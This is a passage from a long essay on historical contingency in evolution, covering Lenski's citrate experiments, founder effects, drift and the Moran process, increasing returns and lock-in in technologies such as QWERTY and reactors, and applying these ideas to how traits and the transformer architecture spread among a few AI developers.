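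This explanation fits the flasks better than Blount's plates. Bacteria on the plates had no glucose to compete for, and Leon and colleagues expect such conditions to hide the influence of earlier history. Yet most of the recurrences on plates also came from late founders. Some earlier mutation may therefore have made it easier for the bacteria to gain the ability to use citrate, as well as to keep it. Leon and colleagues found that the inserted *citT* was somewhat less active in the founding strain than in the late one, which could be part of the reason.

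### How hard is it to evolve citrate use?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long wait came from Lenski's procedure rather than from any difficulty in the innovation itself. They used direct selection, which means growing the bacteria in conditions where only the desired mutant can grow. In some flasks, citrate was the only food. Others also contained a little glucose or glycerol, but the bacteria stayed in them for a week between transfers instead of a day.

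The team obtained 46 independent mutants that could use citrate. The first steps took as few as 12 generations, and refinement came within 100. The team sequenced four of the mutants' genomes and found the same class of changes as in Lenski's bacteria, including rearrangements that put *citT* behind a promoter that works in oxygen. Bacteria with *citT* deleted never evolved the ability to use citrate.

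Most of these mutants descended from K-12, a different laboratory strain, but six came from the strain Lenski had used to found the twelve populations. One of the six appeared after nine weeks in a medium with the same concentrations of glucose and citrate as Lenski's. Nine weekly transfers amount to roughly 60 generations, compared with more than 31,000 in the original experiment.

The timetable probably accounts for much of the gap. With weekly transfers, the glucose is gone for most of the week, so any cell that can extract a little energy from citrate has a huge advantage over neighbours that cannot grow at all. A slow start after each transfer hardly matters on that schedule, though it can be fatal with daily transfers. Repeated rounds of growth also seem to matter. Blount found no citrate users when he spread the founding strain on 490 citrate plates, but weak mutants on those plates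 had no series of transfers in which to multiply and improve.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the rarity of citrate use was an artifact of the experimental conditions. They are right that *E. coli* does not need tens of thousands of generations of preparation to evolve it. When citrate is almost the only food, acquiring the ability looks close to inevitable. But their results do not support their claim that Lenski's experiments "negate Gould's theory of contingency", because an outcome that is nearly certain under one set of conditions can still depend heavily on history under another. They changed the conditions, whereas Blount's first series kept the daily transfers. None of its 42 replays from generation 30,000 or earlier evolved citrate use, but four of the 30 from later generations did.

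Two members of the team, Minnich and Hovde (2025), returned to the dispute in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They accept that Gould may be right in general, but not about this case. They estimate the combined probability of the *citT* and *dctA* changes at about 10⁻¹⁴ and believe that roughly 10¹⁴ cells had lived by generation 33,000, so in their view the long wait needs no further explanation. This is a version of the rare-mutation hypothesis, which has trouble explaining why late founders succeeded more often than early ones in Blount's replays.

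Minnich and Hovde also argue that the founding strain mattered. Lenski used *E. coli* B, in which a gene that helps switch on *dctA* is broken. The K-12 strain has a working copy, so it needs only the *citT* change. They think that if Lenski had started with K-12, all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly, whereas only one had done so as of 2025.

This is evidence for contingency in the dependence sense, although they offer it as evidence against contingency. If they are right, a choice that Lenski made in 1988 for other reasons determined whether citrate use would be common or extremely rare among the descendants. Their argument does weaken the idea that the decisive history had to build up during the experiment, since some of it may have been present from the first day, in a gene that was already broken.

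### Head starts that disappeared

Selection can also erase the effects of history. After 2,000 generations, Lenski's populations had become about equally good at growing on glucose, but they differed greatly on maltose, a sugar they had not been exposed to during the experiment. Blount notes that the variation between them was a hundred times greater on maltose and lactose than on glucose.

Michael Travisano and colleagues used these differences to test how long the effects of history last. *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, a 2018 review by Blount, Lenski and Losos, describes the experiment. Travisano's team took one strain from each of the twelve populations, founded three new populations from each strain, and let all 36 evolve on maltose for 1,000 generations. Some began much fitter on maltose than others, but by the end their fitness was very similar, because the populations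 that started out badly had improved the most.

The result concerns fitness, and populations can become equally fit in different ways. In several later experiments of this type, populations also converged in fitness, but their genes still differed according to their ancestry.

An early lead can also be misleading because the lineage that is behind may be better placed to benefit from later mutations. Robert Woods and colleagues studied another of Lenski's populations, in which one lineage had eventually driven out a second. When they revived four closely related strains from early in the contest, the future winners were less fit than the future losers. Blount and colleagues report that the winners also tended to prevail when Woods's team replayed the contest. The winners had more to gain from later mutations because of an interaction between changes at two places in the genome.

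The winners' success recurred in the replays, so it would be wrong to call it luck. Any accident came before the point where the replays started, in the mutations that gave one lineage more room to improve than the other.

### An extinction that did not repeat

The bacteria that could not use citrate survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations. They were better at using glucose and had evolved to live on substances that the citrate users released. They disappeared between generations 43,500 and 44,000.

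In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Caroline Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) expected that the citrate users had evolved to displace the lineage that went extinct. A mutation that allowed this would have needed hundreds of generations to spread, so it should already have been present in the last sample before the extinction. The team started 20 replays from that sample and another 20 from generation 40,000, each lasting 500 generations. The lineage that had originally gone extinct survived in all 40 replays.

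Survival in all 20 replays does not prove that the extinction was unlikely. If each replay from the last sample had a 14 percent chance of ending in extinction, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. As further evidence, Turner and colleagues took a strain of the lost lineage from generation 43,000 and added it to the population as it was after the extinction. Even 6,000 generations after the extinction, the strain could re-establish itself from a small number of cells, so the citrate users had not prevented its return.

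Nor could the lineage have died out through bad luck in an ordinary transfer. It numbered more than 10 million cells, and each had a 99 percent chance of being left behind on a given day. The probability of leaving all of them behind is less than

0.99^10,000,000 ≈ 10⁻⁴³⁶⁴⁸.

Turner and colleagues infer that something unusual happened in the laboratory, perhaps soap residue in a flask or a fault in the water supply, but they don't know what. The lineage was much smaller than its rival, which would have made it more vulnerable to such a mishap.

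The accidental extinction had lasting effects. By generation 50,000, the reintroduced strain settled at about a tenth of its earlier numbers, which suggests that some of the citrate users had begun to move into the vacant niche. An observer at that point might have concluded that the citrate users had taken the niche by outcompeting its previous occupants. The laboratory has kept one of the replayed populations going as a thirteenth line to compare what happens with and without the extinction.

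### What recurs and what keeps the mark of history

The review by Blount and colleagues covers 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, including bacteria, viruses, yeasts and algae. In 35 of the studies, identical populations evolved side by side. Fourteen started with populations that had different histories, and five restarted evolution from preserved samples. Some studies used more than one design. The reviewers chose the studies for their variety and did not attempt a formal statistical synthesis, so the collection shows which outcomes tend to repeat but not what percentage of evolution is repeatable.

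Fitness in the environment where the populations evolved is the most repeatable outcome. The physical traits behind that fitness vary more, and the genetic changes behind the traits usually vary even more. In Lenski's populations, the same genes often changed, but rarely through the same mutation. There are exceptions in both directions. In one study of algae under high levels of carbon dioxide, five populations that started out the same evolved two very different responses.

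Biologists often explain such patterns with an *adaptive landscape*, an imaginary map on which nearby points are similar sets of genes and height represents fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill. If the landscape has a single peak, populations end up there wherever they start, and the effects of history fade. If it has several, an early mutation may put a population on the slope of a lower peak, where every small step towards the highest peak leads downhill. As Blount and colleagues admit, the weakness of this explanation is that researchers mostly infer the landscape's shape from the outcomes it is supposed to explain.

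The outcome also depends on how much the populations already differ. Selection erases recent, shallow differences fairly well, as it did on maltose, but it is less effective when populations have been apart for longer or have adapted to very different conditions. For example, woodpeckers and aye-ayes, which are lemurs from Madagascar, both feed on grubs they dig out of wood, but they do it differently because they inherited different anatomy. The woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue, and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger.

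Evolution that starts from a rare innovation can be repeatable. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes citrate-using populations that evolved for another 2,500 generations, either in the usual medium or with citrate alone. Many of the same mutations appeared independently in different populations. But some populations seemed to lose fitness, and many cells died, perhaps because the species' inherited physiology was still poorly suited to citrate.

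The traits most likely to recur are therefore those that selection favours in every run and that a population can reach by many small, useful steps. History matters more for innovations that need several changes, especially if the first brings little benefit or does harm in some genetic backgrounds. It also matters for traits that selection has not yet tested. Lenski's populations had been evolving apart for 2,000 generations before anyone gave them maltose, and their growth on glucose had not shown how differently they would grow on maltose.

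## Founder effects and chance when lineages are few

If Minnich and Hovde are right about Lenski's bacteria, a broken gene in one founding strain has kept citrate use rare among its descendants since 1988. Biologists would call that a founder effect. The idea comes from Ernst Mayr, in a 1942 passage that Tyler reprints in *The Real Founder Effect*. Mayr noted that a single pair, or one fertilised female, can start a population. Such founders carry "only a very small proportion of the variability of the parent population", and their descendants may stay unusually uniform even after they become numerous.

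Mayr's example was the reef heron, which is either grey or white. Over most of the species' range, 10 to 30 percent of the birds are white. New Zealand and the Marquesas Islands have no white birds, but on the Tuamotu Islands they make up half the population. Mayr thought the colours of the first arrivals very likely explained these differences. But nobody saw the first herons arrive, so the pattern alone can't rule out that grey birds did better in some places.

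In 2004, a hurricane's storm surge wiped out the lizards on some small islands in the Bahamas, which let biologists study new populations from their founding. The next spring, Kolbe and colleagues released one male and one female brown anole, picked at random from a larger island, on each of seven small islands (*Founder Effects Persist Despite Adaptive Differentiation*, 2012). These islands had low scrub with thin branches. Anoles with shorter hind legs move better on narrow perches, so the team predicted that legs would get shorter on all seven.

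A year later, leg length already differed between the islands. The differences apparently came from the founding pairs, since they had no clear relation to perch width. Over the next three years, selection shortened legs on all seven islands, by 6.5 percent in males and 4 percent in females, but the islands' ranking by leg length stayed almost the same, so the founders' effect persisted. An island's average leg length in 2006 helped to predict its average in 2009, while its vegetation did not.

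Data from seven islands over three years are limited evidence that founder effects persist, and the link between the 2006 and 2009 averages was barely statistically significant. Kolbe and colleagues expect that selection might eventually erase these effects.

### Bottlenecks, drift and hitchhiking

In a *bottleneck*, an existing population shrinks to a few survivors. The sampling works as in a founder effect, but no new population starts. A typhoon in 1775 left about 20 people alive on the Pacific island of Pingelap, and today roughly one islander in ten is completely colour-blind.

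*Genetic drift* is the broader process. It happens in every generation, because some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, and a founding is one unusually severe round of it. Biologists often measure the loss by heterozygosity, H, the probability that two randomly drawn copies of a gene differ. If a population always has n copies of the gene, the expected value after t generations is

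H_t = H₀(1 − 1/n)^t.

Two lizards carry four copies of each gene, so founding a population with two should remove about a quarter of the genetic diversity. Kolbe and colleagues measured an average loss of 23 percent. If each island's population had stayed at two lizards for ten generations, only about 6 percent of the original diversity would have remained. Instead, the populations grew thirteenfold on average in two years and lost very little more diversity. The loss therefore depends as much on how long a population stays small as on how small it gets.

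In *hitchhiking*, selection makes a gene variant common because it lies on the same chromosome as another variant that helps its carriers. Sexual reproduction shuffles chromosomes and eventually separates the two variants, unless they lie very close together. Bacteria that never exchange genes, like those in Lenski's flasks, cannot separate them, so when one cell's descendants take over the population, all of that cell's mutations spread with them.

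Suppose that in ten years every leading AI model opens its answers with a compliment. This would be a founder effect if the first few developers happened to train models that did so. It would be a bottleneck effect if developers had once trained models with many different habits, and the few who survived a financial crash happened to have models that gave compliments. It would be drift if the habit had spread gradually as lineages grew or shrank by chance. It would be hitchhiking if the habit had spread because the model that had it also wrote the best code.

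### Can a founder event create a new species?

Mayr later made the stronger claim that founding a small, isolated population could set off a "genetic revolution", a rapid change in many genes at once that leaves the population unable to breed with the one it came from. Barton and Charlesworth (1984) criticised this theory in *Genetic Revolutions, Founder Effects, and Speciation*. They accepted that founder effects could produce new species if conditions were stringent enough, but considered this one extreme of a continuous range of possibilities. They thought barriers to breeding most likely build up gradually, and that populations can diverge without drastic outside changes or complete geographic isolation.

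Island wildlife inspired the theory that founder effects cause speciation, but it is poor evidence for it. Hawaii has at least 700 species of *Drosophila* flies found nowhere else, and their ancestors probably reached new islands many times as single fertilised females. But according to *Island Radiations Suggest That Speciation Is Caused by Founder Effects*, a CSHL Press textbook note that disputes the view in its title, the Hawaiian flies are about as genetically varied as flies on continents. They also had plenty of empty niches to adapt to. When researchers put laboratory fly populations through repeated bottlenecks, they found no significant overall increase in the flies' reluctance to mate with other lines.

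Washington University in St. Louis' *Founder Events and Speciation* presents the biologist Alan Templeton's defense of Mayr's theory. Templeton thinks critics who object to the randomness of drift have misunderstood it. Mayr's idea was that drift and natural selection interact, because the effect of one gene depends on the others around it.

The dispute does not undermine the more modest claim that founders can bias the traits of their descendants, but the evidence for that claim is mixed. *Rapid morphological divergence following a human-mediated introduction* examined silvereyes, small birds that people brought to French Polynesia, and found that drift alone could account for most of the changes in their bodies and bills. Several studies of other introduced birds could not explain the changes by drift alone, although those populations had also started small.

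### How a few founders lose a common trait

Suppose that a fraction p of a large population has some trait and that n founders come from it at random. Each founder lacks the trait with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them lack it is

(1 − p)^n.

If a fifth of the reef herons in a region are white and the rest are grey, a pair of colonists will both be grey 64 percent of the time (0.8²).

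The same calculation applies to a trait that 20 percent of possible AI developers would have given their models. If only four developers ever get established, the probability that all four lack the trait is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The probability falls below 5 percent only with 14 or more developers, and with 50 it is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000.

A small group of founders can also overrepresent a trait. If 20 percent of developers have a trait, four developers drawn at random can't match that frequency exactly. There is a 41 percent chance that none has the trait, a 41 percent chance that exactly one does, and an 18 percent chance that at least half do.

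Some traits are likely to be lost even if the loss of any particular trait is unlikely, and nobody could say in advance which ones. With ten unrelated traits, each of which 20 percent of possible developers would have chosen, four founders will lack about four on average, and the chance that they lack at least one is over 99 percent.

*Founder effects drive the genetic structure of passively dispersed aquatic invertebrates* simulated populations of small water animals that began with different numbers of founders. Right after founding, genetic differences between populations were half as large with two founders as with one, and close to zero with fifty. The number of founders still had an effect after 4,000 sexual generations.

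Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, uses the same formula to calculate how easily a rare word disappears when AI models learn from text that other models wrote. If a word has frequency p and the new text contains M tokens, the word is absent with probability (1 − p)^M. In one demonstration, a simple text generator trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction produced 120,000 tokens in each generation. The formula gives a word expected to appear once in that many tokens a 37 percent chance of being absent. If the next generator learns only from the new text and gives no probability to words it has never seen, an absent word is lost permanently.

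A batch of text contains so many tokens that only rare words are at much risk of being lost by chance, but with four developers even fairly common traits are at risk. The formula is harder to apply to developers because nobody can measure p, the trait's frequency in the population they came from. Riis could count words in Conan Doyle, but the population of possible developers includes AI companies that never got started, which can't be surveyed.

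### A small advantage among few competitors

Once the founders start competing, their quality matters too. The simplest way to study this competition is the Moran process, which the mathematician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. It models a population of constant size. At each step, one individual reproduces, and its copy replaces an individual picked at random. An individual's chance of being the one to reproduce is proportional to its fitness, as *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) explains. Eventually the whole population descends from one individual, an outcome called *fixation*.

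The probability that a variant starting with one individual reaches fixation is

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

Here ρ is the fixation probability, N is the number of individuals, and r is the variant's fitness divided by that of the other individuals. A 10 percent advantage means r = 1.1. For a neutral variant, which has no advantage or disadvantage, r = 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. The fixation probability is then 1/N, as *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) notes.

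The formula follows from one fact about the process. Whenever the number of places a variant holds changes, it is r times as likely to go up by one as to go down by one. As a result, each further place adds only 1/r times as much to the chance of fixation as the place before it. The first place is worth ρ, the second adds ρ/r, the third adds ρ/r², and so on. A variant that holds all N places has already won, so these contributions must add up to 1:

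ρ(1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1.

With five lineages and r = 1.1, the sum in brackets is 4.17, and ρ is 1/4.17, or 24 percent.

| Fitness of one lineage compared with the rest | Takes over among 5 | Takes over among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 16% | Practically never |
| Equal | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10% higher | 24% | 9.1% |
| Twice as high | 52% | 50% |

Among five lineages, a 10 percent fitness advantage raises a lineage's chance of taking over from 20 percent to only 24 percent. One of the four slightly less fit lineages takes over the other 76 percent of the time. The fitter lineage would need to be nearly twice as fit as its rivals to have a 50 percent chance.

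Among 1,000 lineages, a 10 percent advantage makes a single lineage 91 times as likely to take over as it would be with no advantage. It still usually disappears, because a short run of bad luck can end it while it is rare. Blount and colleagues likewise note that beneficial mutations can die out even in large populations because so few individuals carry them at first. A fairer comparison of small and large populations starts the better type at the same share, such as one lineage in five and 200 in 1,000. If all 200 have the 10 percent advantage, the chance that their type fails to take over is about one in 190 million.

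Weak selection is therefore unreliable among a handful of competitors, and a slightly harmful trait has almost as good a chance as a neutral one. A win is also poor evidence that the winner had a small advantage. Suppose one of five AI lineages drives out the others. It had a 24 percent chance of doing so if a particular trait gave it a 10 percent advantage, and a 20 percent chance if the trait made no difference. Among 1,000 lineages, a win would be strong evidence for the advantage. The number of lineages matters much less when the advantage is large. A lineage twice as fit as its rivals has about the same chance of winning among five as among 1,000.

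### Do AI developers fit the model?

These calculations apply to AI only to the extent that developers resemble the individuals in the mathematical models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that AI models form an evolving population. Its lineages pass on weights, architecture, training recipes or data, and developers are more likely to keep, copy or build on lineages that do better in deployment. The definition applies over a period when deployment conditions stay roughly the same. Such periods may be short, since Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about three months after releasing K3.

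The sampling formula assumes that founders are a random draw with respect to the trait, but developers choose many traits on purpose. If a trait helps a company raise money or attract researchers, the companies that get established will have it more often than chance would predict. Tyler makes a similar point about animals, noting that the first to cross a barrier may be exceptionally strong and therefore a biased sample.

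Chance still plays a part when developers choose deliberately, because they can only choose among the options they notice, and they usually judge a design by a few of its effects. But deliberate choice makes losses easier to repair. A developer that learns its models lack something useful can try to add it, whereas the grey herons of New Zealand have no way to produce white chicks on purpose. Founder effects are therefore probably weakest for traits that developers measure and strongest for those that nobody thinks to check.

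The formula also treats the founders as independent, though companies may hire from the same laboratories and read the same papers. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, gives a version for models with overlapping abilities. If each of N models has an ability with probability q, and ρ now stands for the correlation between them, the probability that at least one has it is

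ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)^N).

For four developers and a trait with q = 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that all four lack the trait from 41 to 60 percent. Four developers who think alike may therefore preserve little more variety than two who think independently.

AI lineages are very unequal in size. In the Moran process, a neutral trait's probability of taking over equals its starting share. If one lineage has half the market and another has 5 percent, their neutral traits have a 50 percent and a 5 percent chance of taking over, respectively.

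It is unclear what N should count. If it counts leading developers, N is about five or fewer, and luck matters a great deal. If it counts customers who each pick a model, N is in the millions, and individual whims average out. A slightly better model should then win quite reliably, unless customers follow one another's choices and magnify an early lead. I think chance most plausibly enters through events that affect a whole company at once, such as a failed funding round, because having many sensible customers doesn't average those out.

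Descent through weights is even more lopsided because it runs in one direction. *Approximating Fixation Probabilities in the Generalized Moran Process* (2011) describes an extreme case in which one member of the population can copy itself into others but can never be replaced. A new variant that appears in a random position among n members then takes over with probability 1/n, however fit it is, because it can take over only if it first appears in that member's position. Cursor was in a similar position when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Its improvements, however good, could not spread back into K2.5's weights or into the other models built on them.

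Rival developers also copy one another, as Moonshot did when it adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. Conservation biologists have a rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from becoming too isolated. Gilestro calculates that one arrival per generation from a large, unchanging source preserves about two-thirds of the source's diversity, and ten preserve about 95 percent, almost regardless of the size of the receiving population. The arrivals in this calculation are pieces of real data in a model's training set. If published research spreads traits among developers in the same way, later models could still acquire a trait that all the founders lacked.

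But copying, like migration between islands, does not always erase a founder effect. About 11 percent of the lizards that Kolbe and colleagues sampled in 2007 and 2009 seemed to be immigrants, yet the islands' populations still differed. Copying can also spread one developer's accident to everybody else, which makes it harder to recognise as an accident.

In one respect, AI is more exposed to chance than the lizards were. The lizard populations grew quickly after they were founded, while the number of frontier developers has stayed small. Each new generation of models is another contest among a few companies, so chance can affect the outcome each time.

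### Traits that come with the winner

Hitchhiking avoids some of these difficulties because it can happen even when a lineage wins on merit, as long as some of its traits had nothing to do with the win. This is likely because customers choose whole models. Someone who wants a model's coding ability also gets its turns of phrase, its gaps in knowledge and its behaviour in situations that nobody tested. Even Cursor, which compared base models carefully, could not avoid getting K2.5's other traits along with the ones it wanted.

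Under the Moran formula, a trait that lowers fitness by 10 percent and starts in one of five lineages has a 16 percent chance of taking over with no other advantage. If it appears in a lineage whose coding ability would otherwise make it twice as fit as its rivals, that lineage's relative fitness is r = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The lineage then has a 47 percent chance of taking over and bringing the harmful trait with it. Customers might choose the model even if they dislike the trait.

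A model's traits are somewhat easier to separate than a bacterium's. Customers can use one model for code and another for letters, and developers can train a habit out of a model or merge its weights with another's. Gilestro treats merging as the counterpart of sexual reproduction, which separates hitchhiking genes from the beneficial genes they spread with. Still, someone has to notice an unwanted trait before trying to remove it, and developers have little commercial reason to look for traits that customers never judged.

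A trait can also accompany success because the successful quality causes it. In Riis's Conan Doyle demonstration, one version of the generator favoured words that would let it continue without reaching unfamiliar combinations. It could generate text for longer, but the text became more repetitive. This was a side effect of what the filter selected for, so it would probably return in a rerun with the same filter, whereas a true hitchhiker would return only if the same lineage happened to acquire it again.

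Comparing lineages can help distinguish a hitchhiker, a trait that came along by accident, from a side effect of training. If training for code makes models overconfident, then good coding models from developers that don't copy one another should all tend to be overconfident. If overconfidence appears in only one lineage and its descendants, it is more likely a hitchhiker.

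## Increasing returns and the dominance of the transformer

In the Moran process, a lineage's fitness does not depend on how common it is, but technologies often become more attractive as more people adopt them. A programming language with many users, for example, has more existing code to borrow, which gives the next programmer a reason to choose it. Economists call this *increasing returns*. It can turn a small early lead into *lock-in*, where leaving the dominant option is very difficult or impossible. Some researchers suspect that this happened with the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models.

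### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard model of such a contest in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), after setting it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose whatever pays best at that moment and keep it. Half of them, the R adopters, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S adopters, naturally prefer B. If n_A and n_B people have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are:

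| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds to the payoff, so they are positive under increasing returns.

R adopters abandon their natural preference once B is far enough ahead, which happens when

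n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R)/r.

Similarly, S adopters switch to A when n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s. Beyond either switching point, everybody chooses the leader, so its lead can only grow.

Suppose that each kind of adopter values its natural preference at 7 points and each earlier adoption at 2. A lead of three is worth 6 points, too little to change anyone's mind, but a lead of four is worth 8. The first technology to get four adopters ahead therefore wins. Until then, each arrival is as likely to raise A's lead, d, as to lower it. If P(d) is A's chance of winning from a lead of d,

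P(d) = ½P(d − 1) + ½P(d + 1).

P must then rise in equal steps from 0 at d = −4 to 1 at d = 4, which gives

P(d) = (d + 4)/8.

A lead of one gives A a 62.5 percent chance of winning, and a lead of three gives it 87.5 percent. From a level start, the contest lasts 4² = 16 arrivals on average, so about sixteen people decide the outcome for everyone who comes later, even if millions do.

The strength of people's preferences still affects the odds. If S adopters preferred B so weakly that they would choose A once it led by two, while R adopters would choose B only once it led by six, A would win 75 percent of the time from an equal start.

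An observer who knew every payoff but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. The outcome would be contingent in both of Beatty's senses, since it is unpredictable from the payoffs and depends on who came first. It also becomes harder to reverse as the lead grows. When A is four ahead, an S adopter gains only one point by choosing A over B, so a small subsidy for B could reopen the contest. When A is a hundred ahead, that gain is 193 points.

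Under diminishing returns, the same accidents would hardly matter. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the best dam sites run out, so later users have a reason to choose something else. In Arthur's model, adopters then switch to whichever technology is behind, and the market approaches an even split regardless of the order in which they arrive. Both technologies can also survive if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

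### Keyboards and the three degrees of path dependence

The best-known example comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, had built a typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the manufacturer Remington finished the layout in 1873. They moved the R to the top row, which let salesmen type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 machines with this keyboard. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and the home row of their "Ideal" keyboard held ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words.

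David thinks touch typing decided the contest. It arrived in the late 1880s, and people learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. A typewriter was useful only with a typist who had memorised its layout. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new machine made the layout more worth learning. Typists could not easily unlearn it, but manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

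David believed that the industry had standardised on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's 1932 layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page otherwise sympathetic to Dvorak, calls the Navy experiments biased at best and fabricated at worst. A controlled test for the US government in the 1950s found no advantage in retraining.

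The QWERTY layout seems to have been less accidental than the legend suggests. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that it solved the jamming problem about as well as anyone could have expected in 1873. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attribute it to deliberate design and business strategy. But the layout outlived the problem it solved, much as citrate stayed in Lenski's growth medium after the penicillin experiments had ended.

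In a later article, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis turned from the keyboard to the theory. *Path dependence* means that earlier choices affect which outcomes are possible later. They separate three claims that people often confuse, each stronger than the one before:

| Degree | General claim | The same claim about the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects, but did no harm | Several architectures would have served equally well, and chance picked one |
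| Second | The choice turned out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known | A better architecture was possible, but nobody could have recognised it at the time |
| Third | Someone knew of a better option that was feasible, and people still did not take it | Developers know of an architecture that would repay the cost of switching, but stay with the transformer |

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two kinds of path dependence are common, but think the third is rare. In one of Arthur's numerical examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B's payoff grows faster as more people adopt it. The first adopter picks A, the next has even more reason to, and nobody ever tries B. If everyone's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, B is better for all of them once there are more than thirty. They can all choose B from the start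 if they know this, and if nobody knows it, choosing A is not an avoidable mistake.

The owner of a technology can also pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that, with a hundred adopters, a sole owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on these payments and a sole owner of B up to 2,090, so B's owner should win despite the slow start. Something similar happened with video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for about two years, but VHS, which had a longer recording time, was outselling it within months of arriving in 1977.

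Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory experiments that support the same conclusion. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. But laboratory markets leave out much of what makes switching difficult, such as years of training and specialised equipment, so they test the theory where switching is fairly easy.

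These objections weaken the claim that markets get stuck with bad technologies, but they do little to rule out the role of accident. First-degree path dependence is enough to make a surviving trait contingent. If two architectures are equally good, we can't predict which one companies will all be using in ten years, even if those companies are well informed and compete with each other.

### Reactors for submarines

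AI architectures have more in common with nuclear reactors than with keyboards, because only a few organisations can afford to develop them. Most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), reports that light water is considered inferior to other technologies. He attributes its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. When a civilian market appeared, light water had a long head start, and its rivals arrived too late to catch up.

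The Navy needed a compact reactor for submarines and did not have to consider which design would best suit civilian power stations, which needed to produce cheap electricity. Its choice still helped determine which civilian reactors the world used, because the early market was tiny. The Navy's unusual needs would have mattered much less if there had been thousands of independent early buyers.

Cowan's later model adds another reason why early trials matter. As Liebowitz and Margolis describe it, each trial improves a technology and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. An untried design remains worse and riskier, so cautious buyers avoid it even if it has more potential. This makes it hard to prove that the wrong reactor won, because its rivals never received the same investment and nobody knows how good they would have become.

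### What a transformer computes

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate between languages. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to combine information from different tokens, then processes each token's vector separately with a small neural network. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

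For attention, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query represents roughly what the token is looking for, the key what it can be found by and the value what it passes on. To update one token, the model compares its query with the key of every token up to that point. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when query and key point in similar directions. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. For all tokens at once,

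Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query. Text generators also block each token from using later ones.

Take the sentence "The lid won't fit the jar because it is bent". To process "it", the model has to identify what "it" refers to. If "lid" scores 2 and "jar" scores 0, and we ignore the other words, softmax gives "lid" a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 88 percent, and "jar" 12 percent. The updated vector for "it" then contains mostly information about the lid.

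Before 2017, the usual choice for language was the *recurrent network*, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, h. At each token x it computes

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t).

A recurrent neural network cannot process the thousandth token until it has processed the previous 999. During training, the whole text is already available, so each layer of a transformer can process all thousand tokens at the same time, mostly by multiplying large matrices. This suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel.

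However, a transformer has to compare every token with all the earlier ones. A text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons per attention calculation, so doubling its length roughly quadruples that part of the work. Parallelism also helps less when the model writes, because the model must finish each token before starting the next.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled matrix multiplication badly. Thinking Machines built a highly parallel computer in 1985, but it suited logic programs better than neural networks, and the company eventually went bankrupt.

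The solution was the GPU, a chip that manufacturers had developed for computer game graphics. In the 2000s, researchers found that GPUs could also train neural networks. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

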